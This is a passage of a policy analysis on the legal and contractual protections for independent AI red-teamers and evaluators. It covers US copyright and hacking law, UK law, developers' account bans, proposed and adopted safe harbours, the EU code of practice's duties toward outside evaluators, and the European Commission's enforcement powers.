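The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* highlights the US Copyright Office's clarification that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, wrote that the ruling had reduced researchers' legal risk (Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*). Both organisations had lobbied on the question and had reason to present a defeat as a partial victory. Their reading is still sensible, because researchers don't need an exemption from a rule that doesn't apply to them. But an exemption would have been safer, because it has the force of law for three years, whereas a judge hearing a company's lawsuit can disagree with the office about what section 1201 covers.

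Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on 24 August 2026. On 28 October, the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That overview does not list the classes, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. Supporters have until 7 December to file evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Good-faith security research is on its list of *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so security researchers will probably keep their protection until October 2030. Anyone seeking an exemption for AI research will have to explain what has changed since the office found that section 1201 was not the obstacle.

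### Britain, and other people's data

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who knowingly gains unauthorised access to a program or data on a computer commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years. The Act has no defence for researchers or for work in the public interest. Customers have the developer's consent to query a model, so ordinary tests should be safe. But British researchers face the same uncertainty over jailbreaks as American ones, and British prosecutors have not published a promise like the one American prosecutors made in 2022.

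Security firms have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards. It would give security testers more certainty than the American policy, because a minister can't withdraw an act of Parliament. A researcher who measures a chatbot's political bias would gain little from it unless the drafters define a vulnerability very broadly.

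Data protection law applies to researchers directly, whether or not the developer approves of their work. Under European rules, a team that collects users' conversations needs a legal basis and has to keep the data safe. Conversations about sleeping pills or depression count as health data, which is subject to stricter rules. Testing a model can also produce personal data, even when the team collects no users' conversations. In 2023, outside researchers got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data, including real people's contact details.

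Researchers sometimes can't avoid personal data, because they are testing whether it leaks. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify people in anonymised data without the consent of the organisation that anonymised it. The Act gives a defence to testers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest, intend no harm and report the result promptly, within 72 hours where feasible. A British team that tried to identify individuals from a company's summaries of chatbot conversations might need that defence.

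If a researcher stumbles on other customers' conversations, the company may also be unsure whether it has suffered a data breach that it must report. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* notes that some privacy laws are unclear on this, and suggests that companies authorise good-faith research in advance to help distinguish it from a breach. This authorisation cannot waive those customers' rights.

Companies have also cited privacy when shutting researchers out. In 2021 Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers' feeds. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

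The table sets out how the three risks compare for some common research methods. Individual terms and national laws differ.

| What the researcher does | Contract | Statute | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions by hand | Normally allowed | Little risk | Little risk |
| Runs a script on a chatbot app | Often forbidden | Weak hacking claim | Unusual traffic may lead to suspension |
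| Publishes a comparison of models | Restricted by some developers | Little risk | Possible where the terms restrict it |
| Jailbreaks the model | Usually forbidden without permission | Unsettled under hacking law | Real risk, above all on dangerous subjects |
| Returns under a new name after a ban | Forbidden | Stronger hacking claim | Likely loss if the developer notices |
| Extracts personal data | Usually forbidden | Data protection law | Real risk |
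| Gets a model to make illegal images | Forbidden | Can be a crime whatever the purpose | Very likely loss |

### Who has actually been banned?

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney while doing work in the public interest, most often by Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many researchers were suspended, what those researchers had done or whether the companies had a good reason.

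"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, who worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney could produce images very close to scenes from well-known films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked his credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open new accounts. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this description is partly his own.

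The closest thing to a legal threat that the paper describes came from a lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times sued for copyright infringement after getting ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims and accused the newspaper of hacking its product to obtain the evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, but a researcher who planned to use similar prompts would have noticed the accusation.

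Reports of researchers fearing punishment are much more common than reports of punishment. Longpre and colleagues heard in informal conversations that some researchers waited to see what happened to the first person to try a method, then copied it closely. Others chose tamer subjects, such as text instead of more disturbing images, or mild attacks instead of dangerous ones. Some shared their findings only with a few friends because they didn't know whether publishing was allowed, so other teams could not repeat the work.

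Fear also seems to have influenced which models people studied. Most outside testing at the time focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's products. A researcher can attack Llama on her own computer without risking an account. OpenAI's products were popular and capable, and the company often enforced its rules loosely, though many researchers were still nervous about testing them. But Llama's downloadable weights and ChatGPT's huge audience would explain much of this pattern even without fear.

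The paper acknowledges that these conversations left out people who had given up on safety research or never started it. If fear drove many of them away, the paper understates the problem. It could also overstate the problem, because colleagues who agreed to discuss obstacles for a reform proposal may have had more trouble than most. More than 350 people signed the open letter for a safe harbour in March 2024, which shows that the worry was widely shared but not how many of the signers had ever lost an account.

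Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, told Congress that companies were "implicitly threatening to ban" independent researchers who exposed flaws. An implicit threat may be unintended. A clause that lets a company close any account for any breach will worry a careful researcher, even if the company has never thought of using it against her. She has no way of knowing, and the companies did little to reassure her. Of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues examined, only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions, and the team could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

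### The bargain proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises. Both would cover research into any model behaviour that the developer's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation as well as security faults.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It declares their work authorised under the CFAA, gives up any claim under section 1201 and waives its terms of service as far as the research requires. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer will make it known that she acted in good faith.

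The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. The developer agrees to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers. It also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts it has suspended by mistake. Without these commitments, a company could keep the first promise and still end a study by cutting off the researcher's access.

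In return, researchers must test only the systems the rules cover, and must not destroy data, disrupt the service or make it worse for other users. If they come across someone else's private data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. They must also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law.

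In 2024 Meta and Anthropic already offered safe harbours for security research, but they reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company could therefore withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company does not have this discretion.

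A developer can waive only its own legal claims against researchers, so it can't protect them from prosecution. Some research on image and video models carries that risk, because asking a model to make certain images can be a crime even when the researcher's aim is to show that the model will make them. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, protection in law.

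### Would criminals pose as researchers?

Anyone can claim to be doing research. The objection is that if a developer had to accept the claim, people who wanted to build a weapon or make abusive images would use it too.

Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour depends on what people do, which a court can judge afterwards. Suppose two people get the same dangerous recipe from a model. One reports the fault the next day, deletes the text and tells nobody else for 90 days, while the other sells the recipe. Only the first has kept to the conditions, so calling himself a researcher doesn't protect the second. He probably wasn't worried about a lawsuit over the terms of service anyway. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, since a court always judges what has already happened.

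Judging people's conduct after the fact works less well for bans. A developer that sees someone extracting a dangerous recipe from a model has to decide within minutes or hours whether to cut that person off, and a researcher and a criminal may have typed the same words. If the developer waits three months to judge their conduct, the criminal may already have used the recipe. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty of a technical safe harbour, and they offer two ways to deal with it.

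One plan in the paper would let universities or nonprofits authorise researchers' accounts. Each institution would use its own API keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to that institution. The paper suggests a trial through the National AI Research Resource. As a precedent, it cites the University of Michigan, which controls outside access to social media data from Meta. The paper acknowledges that companies could undermine the scheme by choosing only a few partners or leaving out critical ones.

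The other option is to let developers suspend accounts first and hear a proper appeal soon afterwards. This needn't be expensive. If a developer suspends 20,000 accounts a month and 2% of the owners say they are researchers, reviewing the 400 appeals at an hour each would take about three people. Some criminals would appeal too, but they would have to supply a research plan and either an institution or past work that somebody could check, and their accounts would stay closed during the appeal.

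For most research, the objection justifies at most a short interruption of the researcher's access. Testing whether a chatbot flatters depressed users, for example, isn't dangerous enough to justify a long one. Research on dangerous biology and cyberattacks still requires checks beforehand, but even then a developer doesn't need to keep the right to sue researchers who follow the rules.

### What companies have changed

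OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope somewhat unclear. A study of whether ChatGPT makes lonely people lonelier is academic and arguably about safety, but OpenAI might not agree that it qualifies.

Other companies protect only security research. IBM (2025) protects researchers who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability", in language very close to the Justice Department's. Anthropic still requires researchers who use its free credits to follow its usage policy. The EU code offers more protection to the outside evaluators it covers, because signatories promise not to retaliate against them by legal or technical means.

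In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give people who study AI flaws, including unintended behaviour, protection similar to what security researchers already had. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it and grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms. The company also promises to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention suspended accounts or appeals, so a company that adopts the text may not have promised to keep researchers' accounts open.

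The announcement names no company that has adopted the text. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but a company can use HackerOne's services without adopting the text. A researcher therefore has to check whether the safe harbour is in the policy of the company whose model she wants to test.

She also has to work out who owns each system, because the promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If an online pharmacy adopts the text for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, it can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but the model's developer has promised nothing and could still close the pharmacy's account. Likewise, a developer that has adopted the text can let a researcher test whether its agent can be tricked into ordering pills, but can't authorise her to interfere with a real pharmacy's website, so she would have to build a fake shop. No company's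 promise binds prosecutors, data protection authorities or patients whose records turn up in the results.

Researchers and companies can still disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which covers its older protections for security research, excludes research done for extortion and refers disagreements to common best practice. Security researchers have had decades to develop such a practice. In AI, Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely about whether to warn a company before publishing, which attacks were acceptable and whether to release the prompts.

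### Why security research is better protected

Companies threatened and sued security researchers for years, until bug bounties became common, the Copyright Office granted an exemption and the Justice Department changed its policy. Each of these protections was designed for research into a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a computer. Someone who studies bias, persuasion or mental health often finds no such flaw, because the model may be working exactly as its developer intended.

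An AI company can also have less reason than a software firm to invite outside research, and more reason to dispute it. A software firm can usually fix a hole in its login page within weeks, and it would much rather hear about the hole from a researcher than from an attacker. A finding that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish, or keeps unhappy people talking late into the night, may have no quick fix and may concern a feature that makes money. Once published, it can also attract regulators and lawsuits.

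Security researchers can also agree more easily than persuasion researchers on what counts as success and when to publish. An attack on an account succeeds if the attacker gets in, and 90 days is normally enough time to fix the flaw. Persuasion has no such clear test of success, and there may be nothing the developer could fix in 90 days.

The lack of protection matters less under hacking law than these comparisons suggest. A security tester may have to access systems without permission, so she needs a promise from prosecutors not to charge her. A psychologist who asks a chatbot ordinary questions through an account she pays for has probably broken no hacking law. She is more at risk of losing her account, especially if she writes as a suicidal teenager and the developer's filters flag her as one, or as someone trying to get around them. She could lower that risk by writing to the developer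 before she starts and keeping a dated copy of her research plan, but the developer doesn't have to read either unless it has promised her an appeal.

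## What does the EU code of practice require after release?

Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise certain outside evaluators free access to a released model, including a version with few or no safety restrictions. They also promise not to retaliate if the evaluators publish negative findings. Few researchers get these promises from a developer's terms of service. Both are in Measure 3.5 of the chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, and they cover fewer people than a quick reading suggests.

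### Duties and examples

Under Measure 3.5, signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" of their models. They do this to find out whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether they need to update the Model Report, the account of a model's risks that they send to the AI Office. They also promise to make "best efforts" to gather information that helps them predict when they will build a riskier model than any they have now.

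The code uses "will" to mark commitments, but these give companies a lot of discretion. Signatories commit to gathering information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a company that tested only capabilities could argue that it had followed the wording. It would still have to explain how this was "appropriate" for a risk that appears in users' lives. Companies that run their own products on a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, also have to monitor the model as part of those products.

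Support for outside scientific study is only one of the eleven example methods that signatories have to "take into account". Others include feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, public leaderboards, frequent talks with the people a model affects, and searches of public forums and known malware for patterns of use. A university can cite the list when it asks a signatory to help with a study, but it has no right to that help. The company may reply that it already learns enough from its bug bounty and its analysis of usage records.

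The company still can't ignore the list. Signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they followed the chapter. The company should therefore be able to explain why it chose a bug bounty over a university study.

These requirements cover only systemic risks. Every signatory has to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories identify any further risks themselves, using a longer list of examples that includes risks to public mental health, discrimination and privacy. Bad advice to a poor sleeper might count as a risk to public health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could argue that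 much older chatbots also gave bad medical advice. If it leaves the risk off its list for that reason, it doesn't have to monitor the advice under Measure 3.5.

### Free access for outside evaluators

The duty to let evaluators in is firmer. For each systemic risk, signatories will give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

- the released version that is most capable with regard to that risk
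- that version's chain of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version, and its chain of thought if available

The company can provide the access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights.

Ordinary customers rarely get the last two items, but even these are of limited use for studying effects on people. The most capable version may not be the most widely used, because many people use a smaller, cheaper one. Signatories also don't promise to keep a version available after they retire it or to give evaluators any usage records. An evaluator can therefore test how the strongest model responds to a poor sleeper, but can't learn how many poor sleepers ask for advice or which version they use.

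The chapter doesn't define "adequate". The $1,000 in credits that companies usually offer an evaluator would hardly be adequate for ruling out a rare failure, which can take tens of thousands of runs. One evaluator would hardly be enough for all four risks either, since few groups are expert in both virology and network security.

Signatories will publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". They may set different criteria, numbers and security measures for each kind of access, so a company could admit 50 groups to the released model and three to the helpful-only version. This is sensible because the helpful-only version is more dangerous if misused. But the measure doesn't require the company to answer applicants by a certain date, give reasons, hear appeals or name the evaluators it chose, so rejected applicants can compare their qualifications with the criteria but can't check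 whether the company applied them fairly.

Companies may use evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. They also promise not to train their models on test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

### No retaliation, on five conditions

Signatories will not take "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing an evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. The evaluators keep this protection as long as they meet five conditions:

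- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
- They don't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, don't pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety and security.
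- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

An evaluator who crashes a service by accident stays protected, because the condition covers only intentional disruption. This is better for researchers than the older safe harbours in which Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge a researcher's good faith. A signatory still judges first whether an evaluator met the conditions, but the AI Office can check whether the signatory keeps its commitments.

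The company writes the disclosure procedure in the last condition and could have used it to forbid publication, so Samwald and colleagues limit what the procedure may contain. The company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. It can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards on biological weapons could qualify until the company has fixed the fault, but a finding that a chatbot flatters its users almost certainly wouldn't. The measure doesn't specify who decides whether a case is exceptional, or set a maximum for the longer delay.

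The clause doesn't stop a company from choosing someone else to evaluate its next model after an embarrassing report. That would be hard to call legal or technical retaliation, and it would be even harder to prove that the report was the reason.

### What independence means

The glossary's definition of "independent external" covers people as well as organisations, so a single researcher can qualify. It rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. Contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies should keep the company from controlling the evaluator's conclusions.

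Dependence is harder to judge than payment. Free access to a model can't be enough to make an evaluator dependent, because signatories have to give it to independent evaluators. A fee might be enough if it is a large share of the evaluator's income. Losing a contract worth 60% of its income would probably force an evaluator to dismiss staff, while losing one worth 2% could have little effect. The glossary gives no threshold. It also leaves unclear whether a university laboratory counts as independent when its professor takes no money from the developer but its department has a large grant from the developer.

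### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

Signatories don't have to give evaluators access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the same risk. Under Appendix 2, a reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment since. The signatory must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

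The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company knows of no other difference, such as in the model's propensities or safeguards, that is likely to make it materially more dangerous.

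Suppose a company releases a model that scores 41% on a virology test, compared with 44% for its reference model, and 70% on a persuasion test, compared with 58%. The company could treat the new model as exempt for biological risks but not for harmful manipulation, so it would still have to give access to evaluators who study manipulation.

The exemption saves companies the cost of repeatedly testing weak models. This is reasonable for weapons risks, because a model that knows less can usually help less, but it is less suitable for effects on people. Two models with equal benchmark scores can differ in how many users come to depend on them, and a cheap model may have far more users than an expensive one. A careful company would count a new memory feature as a relevant difference, but each company decides this for itself. A model from before July 2025 can also serve as a reference even if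 it never went through the full assessment.

The company gives the AI Office its reasons in the Model Report, but the public may not see them, because companies don't have to publish a summary of the report for an exempt model. If a company has no evaluators for a model, researchers may therefore not know whether the company considers the model exempt or has neglected its duty.

### The other duty, in Appendix 3.5

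Appendix 3.5, not to be confused with Measure 3.5, requires outside evaluation as part of a full risk assessment. Signatories do this assessment before they release a model, and repeat it after release if they have reason to believe that their case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. They also repeat it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is due in less than a month. They can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a new assessment doesn't always include a new outside evaluation.

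| | Measure 3.5 | Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | While the model is on the market | During a full risk assessment, before release and sometimes after it |
| **Who qualifies** | Independent evaluators who meet the company's published criteria | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, experience of model testing and proper information security |
| **Access to the model** | Most capable released version, version with the fewest safety mitigations, chains of thought | As appropriate, also activations, gradients and the raw scores behind token probabilities |
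| **Information and help** | None specified | System prompt, relevant training data and past results as appropriate, with computing power and engineering support |
| **Time** | None specified | Enough to do the work, with at least 20 business days given as an example |
| **Test data** | No training on it without permission | No storing or analysing it without permission |
| **Retaliation** | Ruled out on five conditions | No specific clause |
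| **Publication** | Delay of up to 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases | No time limit on delay |
| **Exemptions** | Similarly safe or safer models | The same, and a failed search for qualified evaluators |

Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators deeper access than Measure 3.5 does and better protects their test questions. Under Measure 3.5, a company is allowed to look at an evaluator's results to reduce a risk, and it may well see the questions too. But only Measure 3.5 explicitly protects evaluators against retaliation, so an evaluator working under the appendix would need a similar promise in her contract.

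Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 also treat a shortage of evaluators differently. Appendix 3.5 excuses a company that searched early and found nobody, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 3.5 contains no such excuse, so a signatory with a non-exempt model on the market should have evaluators or be looking for them. Brundage and colleagues read the code as requiring outside evaluation, including after release, at least as far as companies can find qualified assessors, and warn that the small number of assessors may be a constraint.

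### An evaluator, a student and a charity

The chapter gives no examples of who the promise against retaliation protects, so the answers for the three cases here are an interpretation of the text rather than settled law.

**An appointed evaluator** has the clearest case. Suppose a signatory accepts a university team that applied to test its model for harmful manipulation. The team gets the released version and the helpful-only version for free, and finds that the model can talk many volunteers into a false belief. It reports the finding to the company, waits 30 business days and publishes. If the company closes the team's accounts because of the paper, the company breaks its promise, provided the team kept to the five conditions. The team can report this to the AI Office, but the chapter sets up no appeal process for restoring its access.

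**A doctoral student** tests the same model through an ordinary account she pays for herself. She has no ties to the company, so she fits the definition of "independent external". She could argue that the promise protects her too, because the definition doesn't mention appointment. She could also cite the code's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The company would answer that the promise covers only the evaluators it selected, because the promise comes after the rules for selecting evaluators and refers to "the independent external evaluators".

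The company's reading seems more natural, so the student shouldn't rely on the clause. Her argument is stronger if the company provides access by publishing the model's weights, because everyone then has access and the company doesn't select anyone. With a closed model, she would do better to apply for appointment before she starts. Even without an appointment, her work may reach the people responsible for the model's safety, since signatories will look through research papers and other sources for signs of serious incidents.

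A charity surveys 2,000 people about whether a chatbot's advice led them to put off seeing a doctor. It doesn't need access to the model, so it has no account for the company to suspend. It might fear a lawsuit over its report, but it would struggle to claim protection as an evaluator because it hasn't tested the model. The code also gives it no right to the company's usage records, which would help it check whether people remember their conversations correctly.

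The company could still use the survey. The chapter's examples of ways to gather information include surveys of a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. Signatories also recognise that expert and lay representatives of civil society can help them understand those effects. The charity can offer its findings, but the company doesn't have to do much with them unless they bear on a systemic risk it has to assess.

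The code therefore gives the most protection to the evaluators whom companies choose. The student and the charity have to rely on the developer's ordinary terms and general law.

### The argument over the drafts

The experts who wrote the code proposed outside testing in their first draft, as the title of The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* indicates. The chairs of the drafting groups offered developers workshops on the third draft and planned more for civil society and companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

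In their submissions, industry respondents asked for more flexibility. One objected that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond current practice, in which companies let in a few chosen assessors under strict rules. Another wanted companies to have options besides grey-box and white-box access, such as bug bounties or outside contributions to the company's own tests. This respondent also opposed setting qualifications for evaluators before standards existed for judging them.

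The think tank interface wanted a stricter rule. Its *Position Statement* recommended that the code require outside assessment by default and excuse a company only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. Interface argued that without the certainty of such a rule, new evaluation organisations would have little reason to enter the market. It also asked the AI Office to accredit evaluators so that developers would feel safe sharing information with them.

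The final text includes some of what each side wanted. Outside evaluation is the default, and the example of a 20-day public call matches interface's four weeks, although a company may search in other ways. Companies got the words "as appropriate" before the deepest kinds of access, bug bounties among the examples for monitoring, and an exemption for similarly safe models that is wider than the one exception interface proposed. This doesn't show whose arguments persuaded the drafters, because others also commented on the drafts.

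Industry was right that no standards existed for judging evaluators, and the AI Office was still consulting on them a year after the code came out. But that wasn't a reason to leave qualifications out of the code, because without them a company could have appointed almost anyone and called the result an outside evaluation.

Outside researchers wanted a broader safe harbour than the code contains. Their 2024 proposal would have protected anyone who followed the rules, whether or not a company had selected them, and let researchers appeal against suspensions. The code is better for researchers on timing, since it normally lets a company delay publication for only about six weeks, compared with the usual 90 days in the proposal.

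### Who has signed

Besides the six large companies named earlier, the European Commission lists 15 signatories to the whole code: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these signatures may have no effect on outside evaluation, because the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but it has made the same promises to evaluators as OpenAI or Google.

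Brundage and colleagues name Meta and Chinese AI companies, which make up a large part of the industry, as notable absentees from the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers with the code's standard for outside testing before release. Four of them, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are not on the Commission's list of signatories and haven't promised evaluators free access or protection from retaliation under Measure 3.5.

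Brundage and colleagues write that a company that signs the code and follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The code's own objectives make a weaker claim, describing adherence as a way to demonstrate compliance but not as conclusive evidence of it.

### What signatories have done so far

No signatory is known to have published selection criteria or named an evaluator it appointed under Measure 3.5. But a company may have put its criteria in a long compliance document, and it can appoint evaluators without announcing their names.

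In the Model Report, signatories must describe the access they gave to evaluators under Appendix 3.5 and explain why they chose those evaluators. The code has no matching rule for evaluators under Measure 3.5, which makes it hard to tell what access they get or why signatories chose them. Signatories must also outline in their Safety and Security Framework how they intend to follow the chapter. They send the Framework to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

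OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company's Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit the code. The article mentions OpenAI's network of outside testers and its work with the American and British government institutes, but it doesn't mention criteria for choosing evaluators of released models. The framework, a separate document, might include them.

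OpenAI has already given some outsiders the kind of access that Measure 3.5 requires, though before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, evaluators of cybersecurity and biological risks tested models with and without safety mitigations. Several other organisations could read the chain of thought directly, and OpenAI agreed not to retain test data where this was needed. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that such access is technically impossible after release. But it chose those testers for its own launches, so their access doesn't show that an independent group can apply to study a released model.

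Some companies' general safety policies promise less than the code requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one policy a score of 10% for having third parties repeat the company's evaluations. The policy, which appears from its terminology to be Google DeepMind's, says only that the company "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs another opinion. A signatory can't fulfil Measure 3.5 by saying that it "may" use outside evaluators, although it could make the required commitment in a separate document.

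A developer can put that promise briefly. METR, itself an evaluator, published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, and its summary covers the access required by Measure 3.5 in one sentence. METR doesn't claim its draft complies fully with the code, and the example doesn't show what real companies do. A company that adopted the sentence would still have to decide how many evaluators to admit and who should qualify.

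Signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office explained how analysing the use of released models can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). CADE's account doesn't mention access for outside evaluators. Companies can analyse usage records themselves, and they may agree to that more easily than to giving access to outsiders who will publish their findings.

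### Scoring the evaluators

Two days before that meeting, the AI Office held an online workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to apply within nine days. The office selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models or their record in AI governance, and 19 took part. The workshop didn't cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models under the Act.

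The office proposed a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Workshop participants responded positively but also raised questions and concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which presents the workshop report of 21 October 2026. They asked the office to clarify the scoring system and suggested how to score financial and management independence. The office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

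A score could help with the cases the glossary leaves open, such as the evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer. It could also stop companies from choosing friendly but unqualified testers. But the office published its report more than 15 months after the code came out and almost three months after it could start enforcing the rules, so companies had to choose evaluators without the report.

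A demanding score could also shut out people who would bring a different perspective. The organisations the office invited already had experience or standing in the field, and some of them may benefit from high entry requirements. On paper, Appendix 3.4 is more open. People can show expertise through a PhD, recognised publications, equivalent research or engineering experience, helping to design a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. A doctoral student with a good published test could qualify. A patients' association that knows how people with insomnia use chatbots would probably need to join a technical team, because evaluators under Appendix 3.5 must also have experience testing models.

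## What can public authorities demand, and what do they get by agreement?

The European Commission can order a developer to answer questions and provide access to a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The British and American government institutes that test AI models have no such powers, so they depend on agreements with the companies.

### From questions to fines

The European Commission's AI Office usually starts by talking to developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Since August 2025 it has discussed with them how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

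The European Commission can send developers a formal request for information, covering the documents they must keep under the AI Act and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether they comply. According to the Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request.

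The Commission can use these requests to obtain information that a university has no right to see. For example, if a developer has listed harm to mental health among its model's systemic risks, the Commission could ask how the company monitors that risk and what it has learned about people who consult the chatbot every night. But the company would still choose how to count those users and what to classify as a problem.

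The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds on which the Commission can evaluate a model by testing it. The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having requested information first. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Before it asks for access, it can also hold a structured dialogue with the company about the company's own tests and safeguards.

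If the European Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures before a full procedure ends, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law.

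The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request or breaks the Act's other rules. According to the Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up.

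The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, so a developer can't expect to escape a fine by answering slowly. The total is limited to ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### What a developer may have to open

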